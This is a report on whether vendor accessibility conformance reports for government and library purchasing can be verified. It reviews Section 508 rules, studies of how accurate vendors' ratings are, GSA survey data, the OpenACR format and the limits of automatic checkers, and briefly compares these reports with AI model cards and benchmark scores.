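# Can a vendor's attestation about an AI product be verified? Accessibility reports, automatic checkers and government buying

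## What a conformance report is and what verifying one means

Governments seldom examine software in detail before buying it. Officials usually ask the seller for an attestation, a statement by a responsible party that a product or process meets stated requirements. In the United States, the longest-running example concerns accessibility, the design of technology so that people with disabilities can use it. A company that wants to sell a website, program or device to a federal agency rates its own product against a published list of requirements and gives the agency the completed form. Agencies now ask sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) for comparable documents, and they can learn from the long history of accessibility forms what happens when buyers rely on the seller's word.

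### The legal duty

The form exists because of *Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*. Under this law, a federal agency that develops, buys, maintains or uses information technology must give people with disabilities, whether employees or members of the public, access to information comparable to everyone else's. Congress excused agencies where compliance would impose an "undue burden" and exempted national security systems. It left the technical detail to a small federal body, the Access Board. The board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines* adopt the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international list of testable requirements called success criteria. WCAG sorts these into levels A, AA and AAA, from most basic to most demanding. The Section 508 standards include the 38 level A and AA criteria in version 2.0.

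Section 508 places the legal duty on the agency, not the vendor. *How Do I Get My Section 508 Questions Answered?*, a set of answers from federal officials for purchasing staff, last updated in 2009, states that Section 508 "does not impose requirements on contractors or subcontractors". A person who cannot use the product files a complaint against the agency or sues it. If a vendor wrongly asserts that an unconventional design gives equivalent access, and the agency believes it, the agency may still be liable. The vendor, which knows the product best, owes only what its contract promises.

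Purchasing rules nonetheless rely heavily on the vendor's word. Part 39 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the federal purchasing regulation, covers contracts under which agencies place orders as needs arise. Such a contract must identify the items that "the contractor indicates as compliant", and the offices that later place orders must ensure compliance themselves. An agency can still buy a product with admitted faults. If no conforming product is on the market, it must buy the one that "best meets" the standards and document why. In *Findings*, part of a government-wide assessment that the General Services Administration (GSA) published in 2026, eight agencies reported 979 such exceptions in force. A vendor therefore has some room to be candid, although it also knows that the buyer will compare its ratings with a competitor's.

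### The template and the ratings

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, writes a blank form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). Once a vendor completes it for a particular product, it is an Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR). People in the trade often use the two abbreviations interchangeably. The word "voluntary" is a little misleading, because only the choice of template is left to the vendor. GSA, which supports federal purchasing, explains in its *Accessibility Conformance Report/Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT®) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that without some kind of ACR, the purchase may not go ahead unless the government claims an exception.

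ITI's *Voluntary Product Accessibility Template* (2025) opens with a page of particulars: the product's name and its version "if available", the report date, a contact, the standards covered, and a field headed "Evaluation Methods Used", where the vendor describes its testing. ITI makes the vendor responsible for the integrity of the data. Then come the tables, with one row for each criterion and three columns: the criterion, a "Conformance Level", and "Remarks and Explanations". ITI recommends these ratings:

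- Supports: at least one method of using the product meets the criterion "without known defects", or the product gives equivalent access another way.
- Partially Supports: some of the product's functions fail the criterion.
- Does Not Support: most of the product's functions fail it.
- Not Applicable: the criterion has no bearing on a product of this kind.

A fifth rating, Not Evaluated, is open to vendors only for level AAA, which Section 508 leaves out.

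"Without known defects" describes the vendor's knowledge as much as the product, and a vendor that has checked very little knows of very few defects. GSA reads "supports" more generously, telling buyers in *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* (2023) that it implies full conformance and is generally a safe choice, while "partially supports" means that the product does not conform. "Partially supports" can cover anything from a single bad image to a product in which nearly half the functions fail. ITI also lets vendors write "Supports" where the product contains nothing to which the criterion applies, so a "Supports" for live captions may mean good captions or no live video. ITI has filled in "Supports" for every vendor on one row, an obsolete criterion about the syntax of page code.

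### One row of a real report

TeachingBooks (2026), an online database of more than 345,000 resources about books for children and young adults, issued an ACR dated April 21, 2026. The report's first row covers success criterion 1.1.1, Non-text Content, which requires images and other non-text items to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. Blind readers typically use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, and it can describe a photograph only if someone has attached text to it. Purely decorative images should instead be marked so that screen readers skip them.

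TeachingBooks rated itself "Partially supports" and added four remarks, each of which would send a buyer off on a different errand.

| What TeachingBooks asserts | What a buyer would have to do to check it |
|---|---|
| Most non-text content conforms | Choose a sample of pages, list every image on them, judge each one, and count |
| Some meaningful images have no text alternative | Separate meaningful images from decorative ones, then search the page code for missing alternatives |
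| Some decorative images lack the marking that hides them from assistive software | Run a screen reader over the pages and note what it announces needlessly |
| Some content meant to be hidden from everyone is still reachable | Step through the pages by keyboard alone, then again with a screen reader |

TeachingBooks does not name the pages it tested or give any counts, so a buyer who samples pages from so large a collection might find many of the faulty images or none. Where an image does have a text alternative, somebody also has to read it beside the picture and decide whether it is adequate, a task that none of the remarks mention. A book cover labelled "cover" has a text alternative, but a blind reader learns almost nothing from it.

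The Washington Post's *Accessibility Conformance Report* (2026) gives the newspaper's website the same rating on the same criterion, but the remark describes images, including news images and infographics, whose alternative text "fails to convey image content". A program that checks only whether alternative text is present would find nothing wrong with those images. A buyer comparing the two products by these ratings would see no difference.

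The ratings also differ in how easily a buyer can refute them. One meaningful image without a text alternative shows that a product rated "Supports" does not conform to 1.1.1, though it does not show that the vendor knew. To prove that a product rated "Partially Supports" should be rated "Does Not Support", the buyer must show that most of it fails. That takes a defensible sample and a rule for counting functions, neither of which ITI supplies. A cautious vendor can therefore choose an honest rating that is nearly impossible to disprove.

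Careful reading can reveal some errors in a report without any testing. TeachingBooks rated itself "Partially supports" on criterion 1.2.3, which accepts either spoken description of a video's visual content or a full text alternative, and explained that its videos have few pauses in which description would fit. On 1.2.5, which accepts only the spoken description, it entered "Supports" without a remark. Any video that satisfies 1.2.5 also satisfies 1.2.3, so the two ratings are hard to reconcile. TeachingBooks also rated use without colour perception "Supports" in the Section 508 table but "Partially Supports" in the table for the equivalent European standard. Reading alone cannot establish which of two conflicting entries is right.

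### Who does the checking

People who assess products against standards call an assessment first-party if the seller examines its own product, second-party if the buyer examines it, and third-party if a body that is neither seller nor buyer does. An ACR is usually a first-party assessment. ITI suggests that vendors include the information needed for a "Supplier's Declaration of Conformity", the international standard for such statements.

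The Washington Post's report shows how these can mix. Level Access, an accessibility firm, tested a sample of the site in May 2026 with automated tools, manual checks and a screen reader, and its name appears on every page beside the words "Client - Confidential". Although a third party did the testing, the published claim is the newspaper's, and the buyer is not the firm's client. An outside tester brings skill and some independence, which may explain why the Post's remarks are so much fuller than TeachingBooks', but the buyer has gathered no evidence of its own.

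GSA advises buyers to test vendor claims independently "whenever possible", and for websites it points them to Trusted Tester, a published federal test process. Agencies follow this advice unevenly. In GSA's *Findings*, 48% of agencies reported that they "almost always" include accessibility requirements in their solicitations, but only 30% reported that they almost always verify what the contractor delivers, and about a quarter rarely or never verify it. Agencies reported these figures about themselves, so the figures are also attestations and, if anything, probably flattering. GSA also found no meaningful correlation between an agency's score for purchasing practice and the measured conformance of the technology it tested. *Federal Accessibility*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gives an outside view of three departments. It reports that one of them, Housing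 and Urban Development, had paused some of its accessibility work, including verifying test results, because it lacked staff.

### Three meanings of "verified"

In this report, verifying a claim means gathering evidence, independent of the vendor's word, on whether the claim is true of the product delivered. Officials and vendors use "verify" more loosely, so a buyer who hears that somebody has "verified" an ACR should find out which of three questions that person answered.

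**Is the form complete?** A clerk with no technical training can check most of this. Massachusetts gives its purchasing staff a checklist, *Accessibility Conformance Report Review*, for confirming that the report is no more than twelve months old, that it covers the product on offer, that the vendor used more than an automated scan, that it identifies the pages or tasks tested, and that it explains its ratings, including the favourable ones. TeachingBooks' report would pass on date, and on method because it lists three screen readers. It would fail on scope, and on explanation because it leaves the remarks blank for most of its "Supports" ratings. The Washington Post filled in those remarks, but mostly by restating the criterion as a fact about the site, which adds no evidence. Massachusetts warns staff that having an ACR does not guarantee conformance.

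To repeat a vendor's test, a buyer needs the product version, the pages, the tools and their settings, the steps, and the rule the tester used to decide that an item passed. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, notes in *Making VPATs and ACRs More Effective in Procurement* that vendors fairly commonly describe their evaluation method as "General product knowledge", which nobody can repeat. It advises buyers to ask specific questions, and on criterion 1.1.1 to request code samples and an explanation of how the vendor's designers learn to write useful text alternatives. TeachingBooks gave more detail than most such vendors by naming the screen readers and browser, but a second tester would still have to guess which pages were tested. A perfect repetition shows that the vendor reported its test honestly and that the result is stable, but it can't detect problems the test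 ignores, such as poor alternative text.

**Does the claim hold for the product delivered?** Under the statute, the agency has to answer this question, and it is the hardest to answer from documents alone. Products change after the report date. GSA tells vendors that any update, even a bug fix, may call for a new ACR. A news site publishes new images every day, so an evaluation from May is little evidence about a photograph from July, although the same staff probably wrote its caption. The agency may also configure the product or add to it. OverDrive, the company behind TeachingBooks, ends its report with a disclaimer that customization may make the ratings inaccurate and that the document "does not represent a legal commitment" or create any contractual obligation. A buyer that wants the ratings to bind the seller has to write them into the contract, and in GSA's assessment only 38% of agencies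 almost always included compliance clauses of any sort.

The answers do not follow from one another. A vendor that leaves half the form blank may still sell an accessible product, while one that fills in every cell and documents a test anyone can repeat may then deliver a different version from the one it tested.

### False passes and false alarms

Any test, by a person or a program, can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a result of "no problem found" for a product that has the problem. A false alarm is a report of a problem that doesn't exist. On criterion 1.1.1, a program that passes any text alternative gives a false pass to a news photograph labelled "image". A program that flags every empty text alternative raises a false alarm over a decorative border, which should have an empty alternative.

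The difference between false alarms and false passes matters to a buyer. Suppose a site has 1,000 images, and 200 of them break the criterion. A test flags 120 of the faulty images and, by mistake, 40 of the 800 sound ones. The vendor's staff waste some time on those 40. The test misses the other 80 faulty images, a false-pass rate of 80 in 200, or 40%. The vendor repairs every real fault the test flagged, dismisses the false alarms, and runs the test again. The test finds no new faults, so the vendor knows of no defects and can enter "Supports" in good faith, although blind users still encounter 80 images that give them no information. False alarms tend to be discovered because somebody has a reason to dispute them, but a false pass stays hidden until a user encounters it or a different test finds it. How often automatic checkers produce false passes has to be measured.

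AI vendors provide documents with the same structure. A model card is a developer's own description of an AI model's training, intended uses, risks and test results. Many of those results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A buyer can see whether the card is complete, but may lack the exact model version and settings needed to repeat a score. A good score can also be a false pass for the product the agency receives if the vendor has since updated the model or wrapped it in other software.

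## How accurate accessibility reports have proved

Much of the evidence on the accuracy of accessibility reports comes from university libraries. A large library subscribes to hundreds of databases of journals, books and films and cannot alter the software behind them. Like a federal agency, it is legally responsible if a disabled reader cannot use them. Librarians at three American universities have compared vendors' reports with the products, and all three groups found errors in nearly every report.

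### How often the reports are wrong

*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015), a study from Western Kentucky University, compared 17 vendors' reports with the results of an automatic checker, software that tests a product against rules without human judgement. The Section 508 standards then in force had 16 requirements for websites, known as checkpoints, so the reports held 272 ratings. DeLancey scanned three pages on each platform: the main page, the first page of results from a simple search, and the full text of an article. The vendors rated themselves generously, claiming full compliance on 64% of the checkpoints they considered applicable and partial compliance on another 24%.

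The checker could judge only 189 of the 272 ratings. In 37 of those, it found a fault where the vendor had entered full compliance or "not applicable". DeLancey gives the error rate as 19.6%, which is 37 divided by 189. Dividing by all 272 would give 13.6%, but the study has no evidence about the other 83 ratings.

| Outcome | Ratings | Share of all 272 |
|---|---|---|
| The scan contradicted the vendor | 37 | 13.6% |
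| The scan did not contradict the vendor | 152 | 55.9% |
| The checker could not test the claim | 83 | 30.5% |

At least 13.6% of the ratings were therefore wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because that figure assumes that all 83 untested ratings were right and that the checker missed nothing among the other 152. DeLancey confirmed every fault the checker flagged, so false alarms do not inflate the count of 37. She did not look by hand for faults the checker had missed, and automatic checkers miss many because they cannot judge meaning. Each scan also covered only three pages, so it missed any faults elsewhere. None of the scans came across a video, for example, so they gave no evidence about captions.

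The 37 also exclude every rating of partial compliance, since such a rating would lead a buyer to expect faults. On some checkpoints, far more than one in five of the most favourable claims were wrong. Nine vendors claimed full compliance on text alternatives for images, but the checker found images without text alternatives on six of their platforms. Twelve claimed full compliance for their forms, such as search boxes and log-in fields, and at most one of them was right.

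For *Filling the Gap in Database Usability* (2020), Willis and O'Reilly trained a graduate student at Wichita State University to test the library's 351 databases by hand, using a keyboard and a screen reader. The student tried at least three items in each database and judged it on nine criteria. Vendors had supplied reports for 227 of the databases. The student's findings matched the vendor's claims on every criterion for only 10 of these (4%). They differed on one criterion for 138 (61%) and on two or more for 79 (35%).

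Willis and O'Reilly's 4% success rate is far lower than DeLancey's because it counts whole reports, while DeLancey's counts individual ratings. A single wrong rating makes a whole report count as inaccurate. Counted by report, DeLancey found discrepancies in 16 of 17, or 94%, and Willis and O'Reilly found them for 217 of 227 databases, or 96%. DeLancey's 37 errors come to about two per report. A buyer should expect a report to contain at least one mistake, but most of its ratings to survive a quick test.

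The Wichita percentages are less reliable than the large sample makes them appear. Databases from the same vendor tend to share a platform, so one badly built feature can produce dozens of mismatches. Willis and O'Reilly mention that 48 vendors, 62% of the total, supplied no report, which implies that all 227 databases came from only about 30 companies. The platforms also changed while the student was testing them.

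Some mismatches may be disagreements about what a requirement means. The most common one concerned "skip navigation", a link that lets keyboard users jump past the menus at the top of a page. Many databases had such a link, but on search results pages it often led to the filters in the margin instead of the results. A vendor could say that the link exists and skips something, but someone using a screen reader would still have to step through every filter to reach the first article.

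### Which errors matter to a reader

An error rate doesn't show how serious each error is. By the counts in DeLancey's appendix, at least 28 of her 37 contradictions fall under three checkpoints, which cover images, forms, and the titles of frames (sections of a page that load separate content). Most of the untitled frames held social media buttons or the vendor's own advertising, where a missing title matters little to a blind reader, but a few held a log-in box or a tool for saving articles. The form faults ranged from duplicated internal identifiers, which DeLancey classes as minor, to search boxes with no label.

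One of the worst barriers hardly appeared in the reports. Many databases deliver articles as PDF files, and a PDF made by scanning a printed page is only a picture, which a screen reader cannot read. None of the 16 checkpoints clearly covered PDFs, and 12 of the 17 vendors did not mention them. A vendor could therefore fill in every row correctly and still sell a database whose articles a blind student could not read. Five years later, Willis and O'Reilly found that databases scored lowest on downloadable files out of nine criteria, averaging 51%. Databases that came with a vendor's report scored 41% on this criterion, compared with 67% for those without one.

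Across all nine criteria, databases with a report averaged 74% and those without averaged 67%. The gap is small enough that a buyer can infer little about a product from whether its vendor has completed the form.

The studies give more support to other explanations for the errors than to bad faith. One vendor in DeLancey's sample claimed to provide skip navigation because its "pages can be bookmarked", which has nothing to do with the requirement. Another wrote only that its forms "should" work with assistive technology. Some vendors marked themselves down for lacking a text-only version of their site, which the standards required only where no other remedy was possible. When DeLancey asked one vendor about faulty image maps (pictures with clickable regions) that it had reported as not applicable, the vendor apologized and promised to correct both the report and the site. Willis and O'Reilly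 suspected that the mismatches they found came mainly from out-of-date reports, and also from misunderstanding of disabled users' needs, but their test could not separate the two causes.

### Telling a reliable report from an unreliable one

Few buyers can afford to test every product as the Wichita student did. Zavala and Reidsma (2020), in *Trust, But Verify*, designed a much cheaper check at Grand Valley State University. They first read 65 detailed accessibility reviews that a consortium of universities had published, and found that nearly every product suffered from the same handful of faults. They chose five that staff without special training could look for:

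- missing or disordered headings
- images without text alternatives
- form fields without proper labels
- poor contrast between text and background
- trouble moving around the page by keyboard

The tester opens a page that readers commonly use, such as the page for a single article, and runs a browser extension called WAVE, which marks likely faults of the first four kinds. Because WAVE cannot distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones, the tester has to look at each image it flags. The tester then presses the Tab key repeatedly to check that the highlight moves in a sensible order, stays visible and never gets stuck. The procedure takes three to five minutes. Zavala and Reidsma applied it to seven major vendors in just under 90 minutes, including the time spent writing detailed notes.

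All seven had faults that their reports did not mention. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, had claimed to meet every guideline, but its platform was the worst of the seven. Images lacked text alternatives, headings and buttons were empty, and the search bar gave no visible sign when a keyboard user reached it. The article appeared as a picture with the text alternative "free first page". Near the end of the page, the keyboard highlight became trapped in a loop between the social media icons and the browser's controls.

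The testers deliberately looked for faults that most products have, so seven out of seven is not an error rate. A good result could not have confirmed a report either, since it would have covered only five tests on a page or so. The method can only refute a report, but it takes very little effort, and one clear refutation gives a buyer reason to doubt the rest of the document.

Zavala and Reidsma also advise readers on how to judge a report before any testing. They take "Partially Supports" with a specific explanation as a good sign, because anyone who tests a website thoroughly will find faults, and they treat a claim of full support on everything as a warning. Their own results mostly support this advice. ProQuest and EBSCO, two large database companies, admitted to limited problems with contrast, images and forms, and the testers found that they had generally described those problems correctly.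 Wiley fits the advice less well, because it had also listed many faults but the testers found others in areas where it had claimed to do well, such as labels and the visible keyboard highlight. The study covered only seven vendors, and only one claimed perfection, so the advice is no more than a sensible rule of thumb.

A report's age is another clue to its accuracy, though it can mislead. ProQuest's and EBSCO's reports were less than six months old. Oxford University Press had finished its report in 2017, and in it had admitted to missing text alternatives and to areas that keyboard users could not reach. The report was still largely accurate more than two years later, when the testers found the same problems, because nobody had repaired the site.

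Vendors have since become better at producing recent reports. Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026), in *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, looked at 15 from academic publishers and database companies. All but one dated from 2024 or 2025, and 13 were freely available on the vendor's website, whereas DeLancey had found only one of her 17 there. Nine vendors named the people who had done the testing, and in seven of those cases they were the vendor's own staff. Tucker and colleagues did not test whether the ratings were true. (They quote the match rate from Wichita as 10%, but ten was the number of databases and the rate was 4%.)

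They also interviewed four librarians whose work includes assessing accessibility. One, with more than a decade of experience, had seen reports become more accurate over the years but still thought that they "should not be taken at face value". Another said that some vendors updated their reports yearly, while others had reports that were five or six years old. A third, who had about 100 providers to assess in a hurry, said that accessibility had "kind of eaten my job". At Zavala and Reidsma's pace, spot-checking 100 providers would take a little over 20 hours, including note-taking. Four interviews can show how some buyers use these reports, but not how much accuracy has improved.

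### What federal agencies report about themselves

The broadest evidence on federal purchases comes from a survey of agencies in GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*. Agencies complain that vendors' accessibility reports remain "inconsistent or unreliable" and that they have to do more of their own checking as a result. 30% of agencies almost always verify what a contractor delivers, 13% often do and 23% sometimes do. When agencies find a fault, 45% almost always raise it with the vendor.

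GSA's methods appendix, *Appendix A*, states that no one independently validated the agencies' answers. Officials checked that each submission was complete and that no agency had reported more conforming items than it had tested. One agency had, and GSA scored it as fully conformant. A purchasing clerk checks a vendor's form in much the same way, by looking for gaps and impossible entries.

Survey data of this kind are still useful for comparing answers. Officials have a reason to overstate how often they require accessibility and how often they verify it, so the gap between the 48% that almost always require it and the 30% that almost always verify it is probably real, even if both figures are too high. About a quarter of agencies admitted that they rarely or never verify deliverables, and those answers deserve more trust because they reflect badly on the agencies giving them. The survey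 cannot show whether the agencies that do verify do it well, or what proportion of vendors' ratings are false. Sixty agencies responded and 43 did not, and an agency with a neglected accessibility programme seems more likely to ignore a questionnaire about it.

Agencies' purchasing scores had no meaningful correlation with the conformance of the technology they tested. The conformance score is too weak a measure to show from this that demanding accessibility from vendors achieves nothing, partly because it covers so little. Agencies had tested only about 5% of their software and 4% of their hardware in the past year, and they chose which items to test. If one agency tests ten programs it already trusts and nine conform, while another tests 500 and 250 conform, the first reports 90% and the second 50%, although the second knows far more about what it owns. GSA acknowledges in *Findings* that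 agencies with broader testing tend to report lower conformance.

The scoring makes the results even less reliable. An agency received full marks for any type of technology it declared "not applicable", and GSA counted a blank cell in a table of test results as a pass. An agency that had web pages but submitted no results for them got a zero, the same as one whose pages had all failed. The score also reflects purchasing poorly, because only two of its nine equally weighted parts concern hardware and software. The other seven concern web pages, documents and videos. Agencies presumably produce many of these themselves, so a stricter contract with a software company would not fix problems such as missing headings in an agency's own PDF.

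GSA found a moderate positive correlation between conformance and an agency's score for testing and repairing its technology. This fits the librarians' experience that claims need testing, but the correlation comes from the same self-reported data, and well-staffed agencies may do better on both measures.

### Reports that software can read

GSA has also tried to improve the reports themselves. Vendors generally supply them as Word or PDF files, which are hard to search, and GSA's *OpenACR* describes them as a "static snapshot" of the product at the time of writing. The OpenACR format stores the same information as structured text. For each criterion, it has labelled fields for the number, the part of the product concerned, the rating and any remarks. Vendors can write the file by hand or use a free online editor, which GSA introduced in *Evaluating your agency's accessibility just got a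 whole lot easier* (2024).

GSA's *OpenACR CLI* documents a companion program that then validates the file. The program compares the file with a schema, a formal description of its allowed and required fields. If the user also supplies the official catalogue of criteria, the program rejects a criterion that does not exist, such as 100.100.100, and any rating outside the permitted list.

The OpenACR schema requires a report to include only a title, a product name and its author's e-mail address. The product's version, the date, the evaluation methods and the tables of ratings are all optional. A vendor could therefore leave out everything a buyer needs to repeat the test and still pass the basic validation. GSA could easily tighten the schema so that software could confirm that a report is complete.

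The validator cannot confirm that a report is true. GSA's developers keep a sample file for testing it, and the validator returns "Valid!" for that file. The web version, GSA's *Lorem Ipsum Accessibility Conformance Report*, has remarks in the mock Latin that designers use as filler. The file passes, as intended, because the filler is in the right fields beside permitted ratings. The validator reads only the report and has no access to the product, so it can pass a line of nonsense as easily as a careful description of a faulty search box.

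The format still makes some useful checks much faster. A buyer could compare two editions of a report to see which ratings had changed, list every product whose report is more than a year old, or search for contradictions like the ones in TeachingBooks' ratings for video description. An OpenACR file contains only the ratings that somebody entered, so it can't by itself provide the "ongoing, automated accessibility testing" that GSA hopes it will enable. A buyer would have to run a separate tool on the product itself to test it continuously.

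GSA also plans a central repository, which would save agencies from each requesting the same report from the same vendor. It had a trial version by early 2026, and in a June notice GSA (2026) said it intends to encourage vendors to upload their reports. GSA's existing public *Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR) Library* covers only GSA's own tools and courses. In March 2026 it listed nine, and three of their reports were still "Pending".

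Librarians disagree about how much a shared collection would help. In 2015 DeLancey called for an open repository of vendors' reports and buyers' test results, because it wastes money for every library to test the same product. The librarians whom Tucker and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint. Zavala and Reidsma came to think that storing test results was not worth the trouble, because results go out of date as soon as the vendor releases a new version, and each library could do a fresh check in five minutes. Their argument is strong for quick checks but weaker for tests that take days. Even a year-old record that another buyer had disproved a rating would be valuable, because the next buyer would know where to look first.

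### The vendors' side

Vendors can fairly object that many of them release new versions continuously, and GSA observes that most reports do not keep up with them. A company that updates its software every two weeks would have to evaluate it against 38 criteria 26 times a year to keep its report strictly current. Some of the ratings that did not match at Wichita may therefore have been true of an earlier version. This is a good excuse for a report that is a few months behind, but hardly for one that is five years old, and a vendor can always state the version and date so that the buyer knows what the ratings describe.

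Vendors also point out that much of the content on their platforms is not theirs. Several told DeLancey that they could not answer for other publishers' material, even when they hosted it. PKP, whose software runs academic journals, disclaims liability in its OpenACR file for inaccessible content "submitted or uploaded by a third party". The argument is persuasive for PKP, which has no say in what editors publish with its software. It is less persuasive for a company that sells access to articles, because the articles are what the library is paying for. Such a vendor can at least record the limitation accurately. One in DeLancey's study rated itself partially compliant on flickering content because it could not vouch for other publishers' pages, and she called this "refreshingly honest". All the others claimed full compliance or entered "not applicable".

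Vendors told DeLancey that captioning and describing their existing videos would be prohibitively expensive, and many had no plans to do it. Of the 13 vendors that considered the requirement applicable, almost half admitted in their reports that they did not comply at all. Admitting a fault may carry little commercial risk when it is obvious and common to the whole industry.

Elsewhere a candid entry can lose a vendor a sale. Suppose two products have the same unlabelled search box. One vendor tests its product, finds the fault and enters "Partially Supports", while the other doesn't test and enters "Supports". An official who compares the two forms will prefer the second product, and federal rules that favour whichever product "best meets" the standards seem to justify the choice. This argument is based on incentives rather than a count of lost contracts. Vendors do appear wary of making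 their reports public, however. In WebAIM's *If you have to ask, is it accessible?*, a researcher who helped compile a directory of educational technology found that most vendors with a completed report released it only on request. They may fear comparison with competitors or just want a sales contact.

How much a vendor loses by admitting faults depends on how buyers use the reports. An official who only compares ratings favours a vendor that never checked for faults over one that found and reported them. Zavala and Reidsma tested the products, gave credit to the companies that had described their own faults, and passed Taylor & Francis's incorrect report to the colleagues who would negotiate the next licence with the company.

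## What automatic accessibility checkers can and cannot test

Many buyers have no time to test products by hand and run an automatic checker instead, as DeLancey did on the 17 library platforms. A scan takes seconds, many checkers are free, and the result doesn't depend on the vendor's claims. How much the result proves depends on which faults the checker can detect.

### How a checker works

A browser turns the code of a web page into a structured list of elements, such as headings, images, links and form fields. A checker applies fixed rules to that list. One rule reports every image that has no text alternative. Another calculates the colour contrast between each piece of text and its background, and reports any text below the required minimum. Fixed rules give repeatable results. In *Comparing automatic accessibility testing tools*, Lempola, Poranen and Zhang scanned each of their test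 pages twice with three free checkers, and each checker gave the same results both times.

The image rule catches a missing text alternative but accepts any text. If a photograph of a flooded street had the alternative "Mayor opens new library", the rule would pass it, because nothing in the code shows what is in the picture. Similarly, software can detect whether a video has a caption track but not whether the captions are any good (HTML5 Accessibility, *A tools errand*, 2025).

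Keyboard order is even harder to test automatically. People who cannot use a mouse press the Tab key to move between controls, and the order should make sense for the page. In a payment form, for example, the card number should come before the "Pay" button. Software can list the order, but whether it makes sense depends on what the controls are for. The order may also change when the user opens a menu, and a checker that reads the page only as it first loads will miss that change.

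*The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* gives counts from audits in which staff at Deque, a company that makes checkers, used both software and manual tests. In these audits, the software's success varied sharply with the kind of fault.

| Requirement | Faults recorded | Share found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of text (1.4.3) | 88,714 | 83% |
| Text alternatives (1.1.1) | 23,701 | 68% |
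| Keyboard operation (2.1.1) | 9,412 | 2% |
| Keyboard order (2.4.3) | 9,553 | 0% |
| Captions on recorded video (1.2.2) | 212 | 0% |

Some checkers leave doubtful items for a person to decide. The PDF of Deque's report ends with the results of a scan of the document itself, under a headline saying that the checker found no problems. Thirty rules are marked "Passed". Two others, on reading order and colour contrast, are marked "Passed manually", so a person must have entered those results. Anyone who read only the headline would think the software had made those two judgements.

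### Three ways to measure a checker

A percentage in a checker's advertising can refer to any of three quantities:

- Coverage is the share of success criteria for which the tool has at least one test.
- Completeness is the share of actual faults that the tool finds. Every fault it misses is a false pass.
- Correctness is the share of the tool's reports that are true. The others are false alarms.

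A program whose only rule concerned missing text alternatives would almost always be correct, and would miss nearly everything else.

*Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013), the best-known early benchmark, compared six tools with the judgement of experts. The tools covered at most half of the criteria in WCAG 2.0 and found between 14% and 38% of the violations. Some of the tools that found more violations were also less accurate, with only 66% to 71% of their reports correct. A tool can find more violations by flagging anything suspicious, but its users then have to check many elements that have nothing wrong with them.

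Karl Groves, an accessibility consultant who has built checkers, criticizes the study in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers*. He objects that it does not give the tools' versions or settings, that the experts followed no fixed method, and that three of the six tools examined only the code as the server sent it, before the browser had turned it into the page that people use. A colleague of Vigo's, who had not read the critique, restated the study's case in Bugs Become Features' *Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools Only Produce a 60-70% Correctness*. He stressed that four experts, one of them blind, had set the standard for comparison, and that anyone could repeat the test with other pages or tools. Groves's point about the outdated tools is a good reason to disregard the 14%, but it casts less doubt on the 38%, the best result of the six. Mistakes by the experts could even have made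 the tools look better than they were, because a fault that nobody noticed does not count as a miss.

Coverage figures depend on what counts as covered. Lempola and colleagues found that their three checkers together had tests for 37 of the 78 criteria in WCAG 2.1, or 47%, counting warnings that a person must follow up. *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools* (Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson, 2025) puts the coverage of the tools run on Swedish public websites at only one sixth. Much of the difference may come from the warnings. WAVE, one of the checkers in the Finnish study, covers 22 criteria with warnings included and 13 without them, and 13 is one sixth of 78. With or without warnings, a criterion counts as covered if a tool has a single test for it, even if the tool misses most of the ways a page can fail it.

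Lempola and colleagues also noticed a difficulty in comparing a scan with a vendor's report row by row. When a form field has no label, WAVE records a failure of four criteria, a checker called LERA records two, and IBM's checker records one, which is not among WAVE's four. The same fault could therefore contradict different rows of the ACR depending on which tool the buyer uses.

### How one toolmaker reached 57%

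Deque reported that its software found 169,242 of the 294,958 faults recorded in first audits of more than 13,000 pages, or 57.38%. It published these counts to disprove the common belief that automatic testing covers only 20% to 30% of accessibility. Deque accepts the calculation behind that belief, which counts criteria, since its own software found faults under only 16 of the 50 level A and AA criteria in WCAG 2.1, or 32%. But it argues that individual faults are a better measure of the work ahead, because ten unlabelled fields break only one criterion but a developer usually has to repair them one at a time.

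Counting individual faults instead of criteria raises the figure from 32% to 57% for the same software. Contrast is a large part of the reason, since it accounts for 30% of all the faults in the sample and 44% of those the software found. One badly chosen grey may give a page dozens of faint labels, and software can measure their contrast with simple arithmetic.

A smaller part of the 57%, about four percentage points, comes from criterion 4.1.1, the obsolete requirement on code syntax. Deque's software found 31,137 of the 34,488 faults under it. Excluding all faults under that criterion leaves 138,105 found out of 260,470, or 53%. Steve Faulkner, an accessibility specialist, gave a much lower figure of 31% in a 2023 talk, which the consultant Adrian Roselli quotes in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*. Faulkner's figure matches an unweighted average of the percentages in the rows of Deque's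 table. That average gives 2,173 faults in declaring a page's language the same weight as 88,714 contrast faults.

If contrast is left out as well, the software's share falls to 37%, close to the best result in Vigo's benchmark. Contrast faults are barriers for people with poor sight, so they belong in any total. But if a vendor has already fixed its contrast faults, the buyer should expect a checker to find a much smaller share of the problems that remain.

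Roselli complains that buyers do not know what "issues" means. In an informal Twitter poll of 206 people, 43% took it to mean success criteria and 38% took it to mean the tool's own list of items. He advises buyers to make the vendor define the word. For *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews* (2023), Roselli tested one popular site's home page by hand and found 37 distinct failures under 18 criteria. The four free checkers he ran reported between zero and five, and Deque's reported two. All four missed a failure he rated as critical, in which a menu's last item slid out of reach when the page was enlarged to 200%.

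Roselli reviewed a single page by himself, and nobody checked his work. He also counted a fault that recurred in 28 links as one failure, while Deque's method would probably count it as 28. The site's developers may have run a checker before his review and fixed what it found, which would have left mainly the faults that checkers cannot find. Buyers are left with the same kinds of faults when a vendor scans and fixes its product before completing an ACR.

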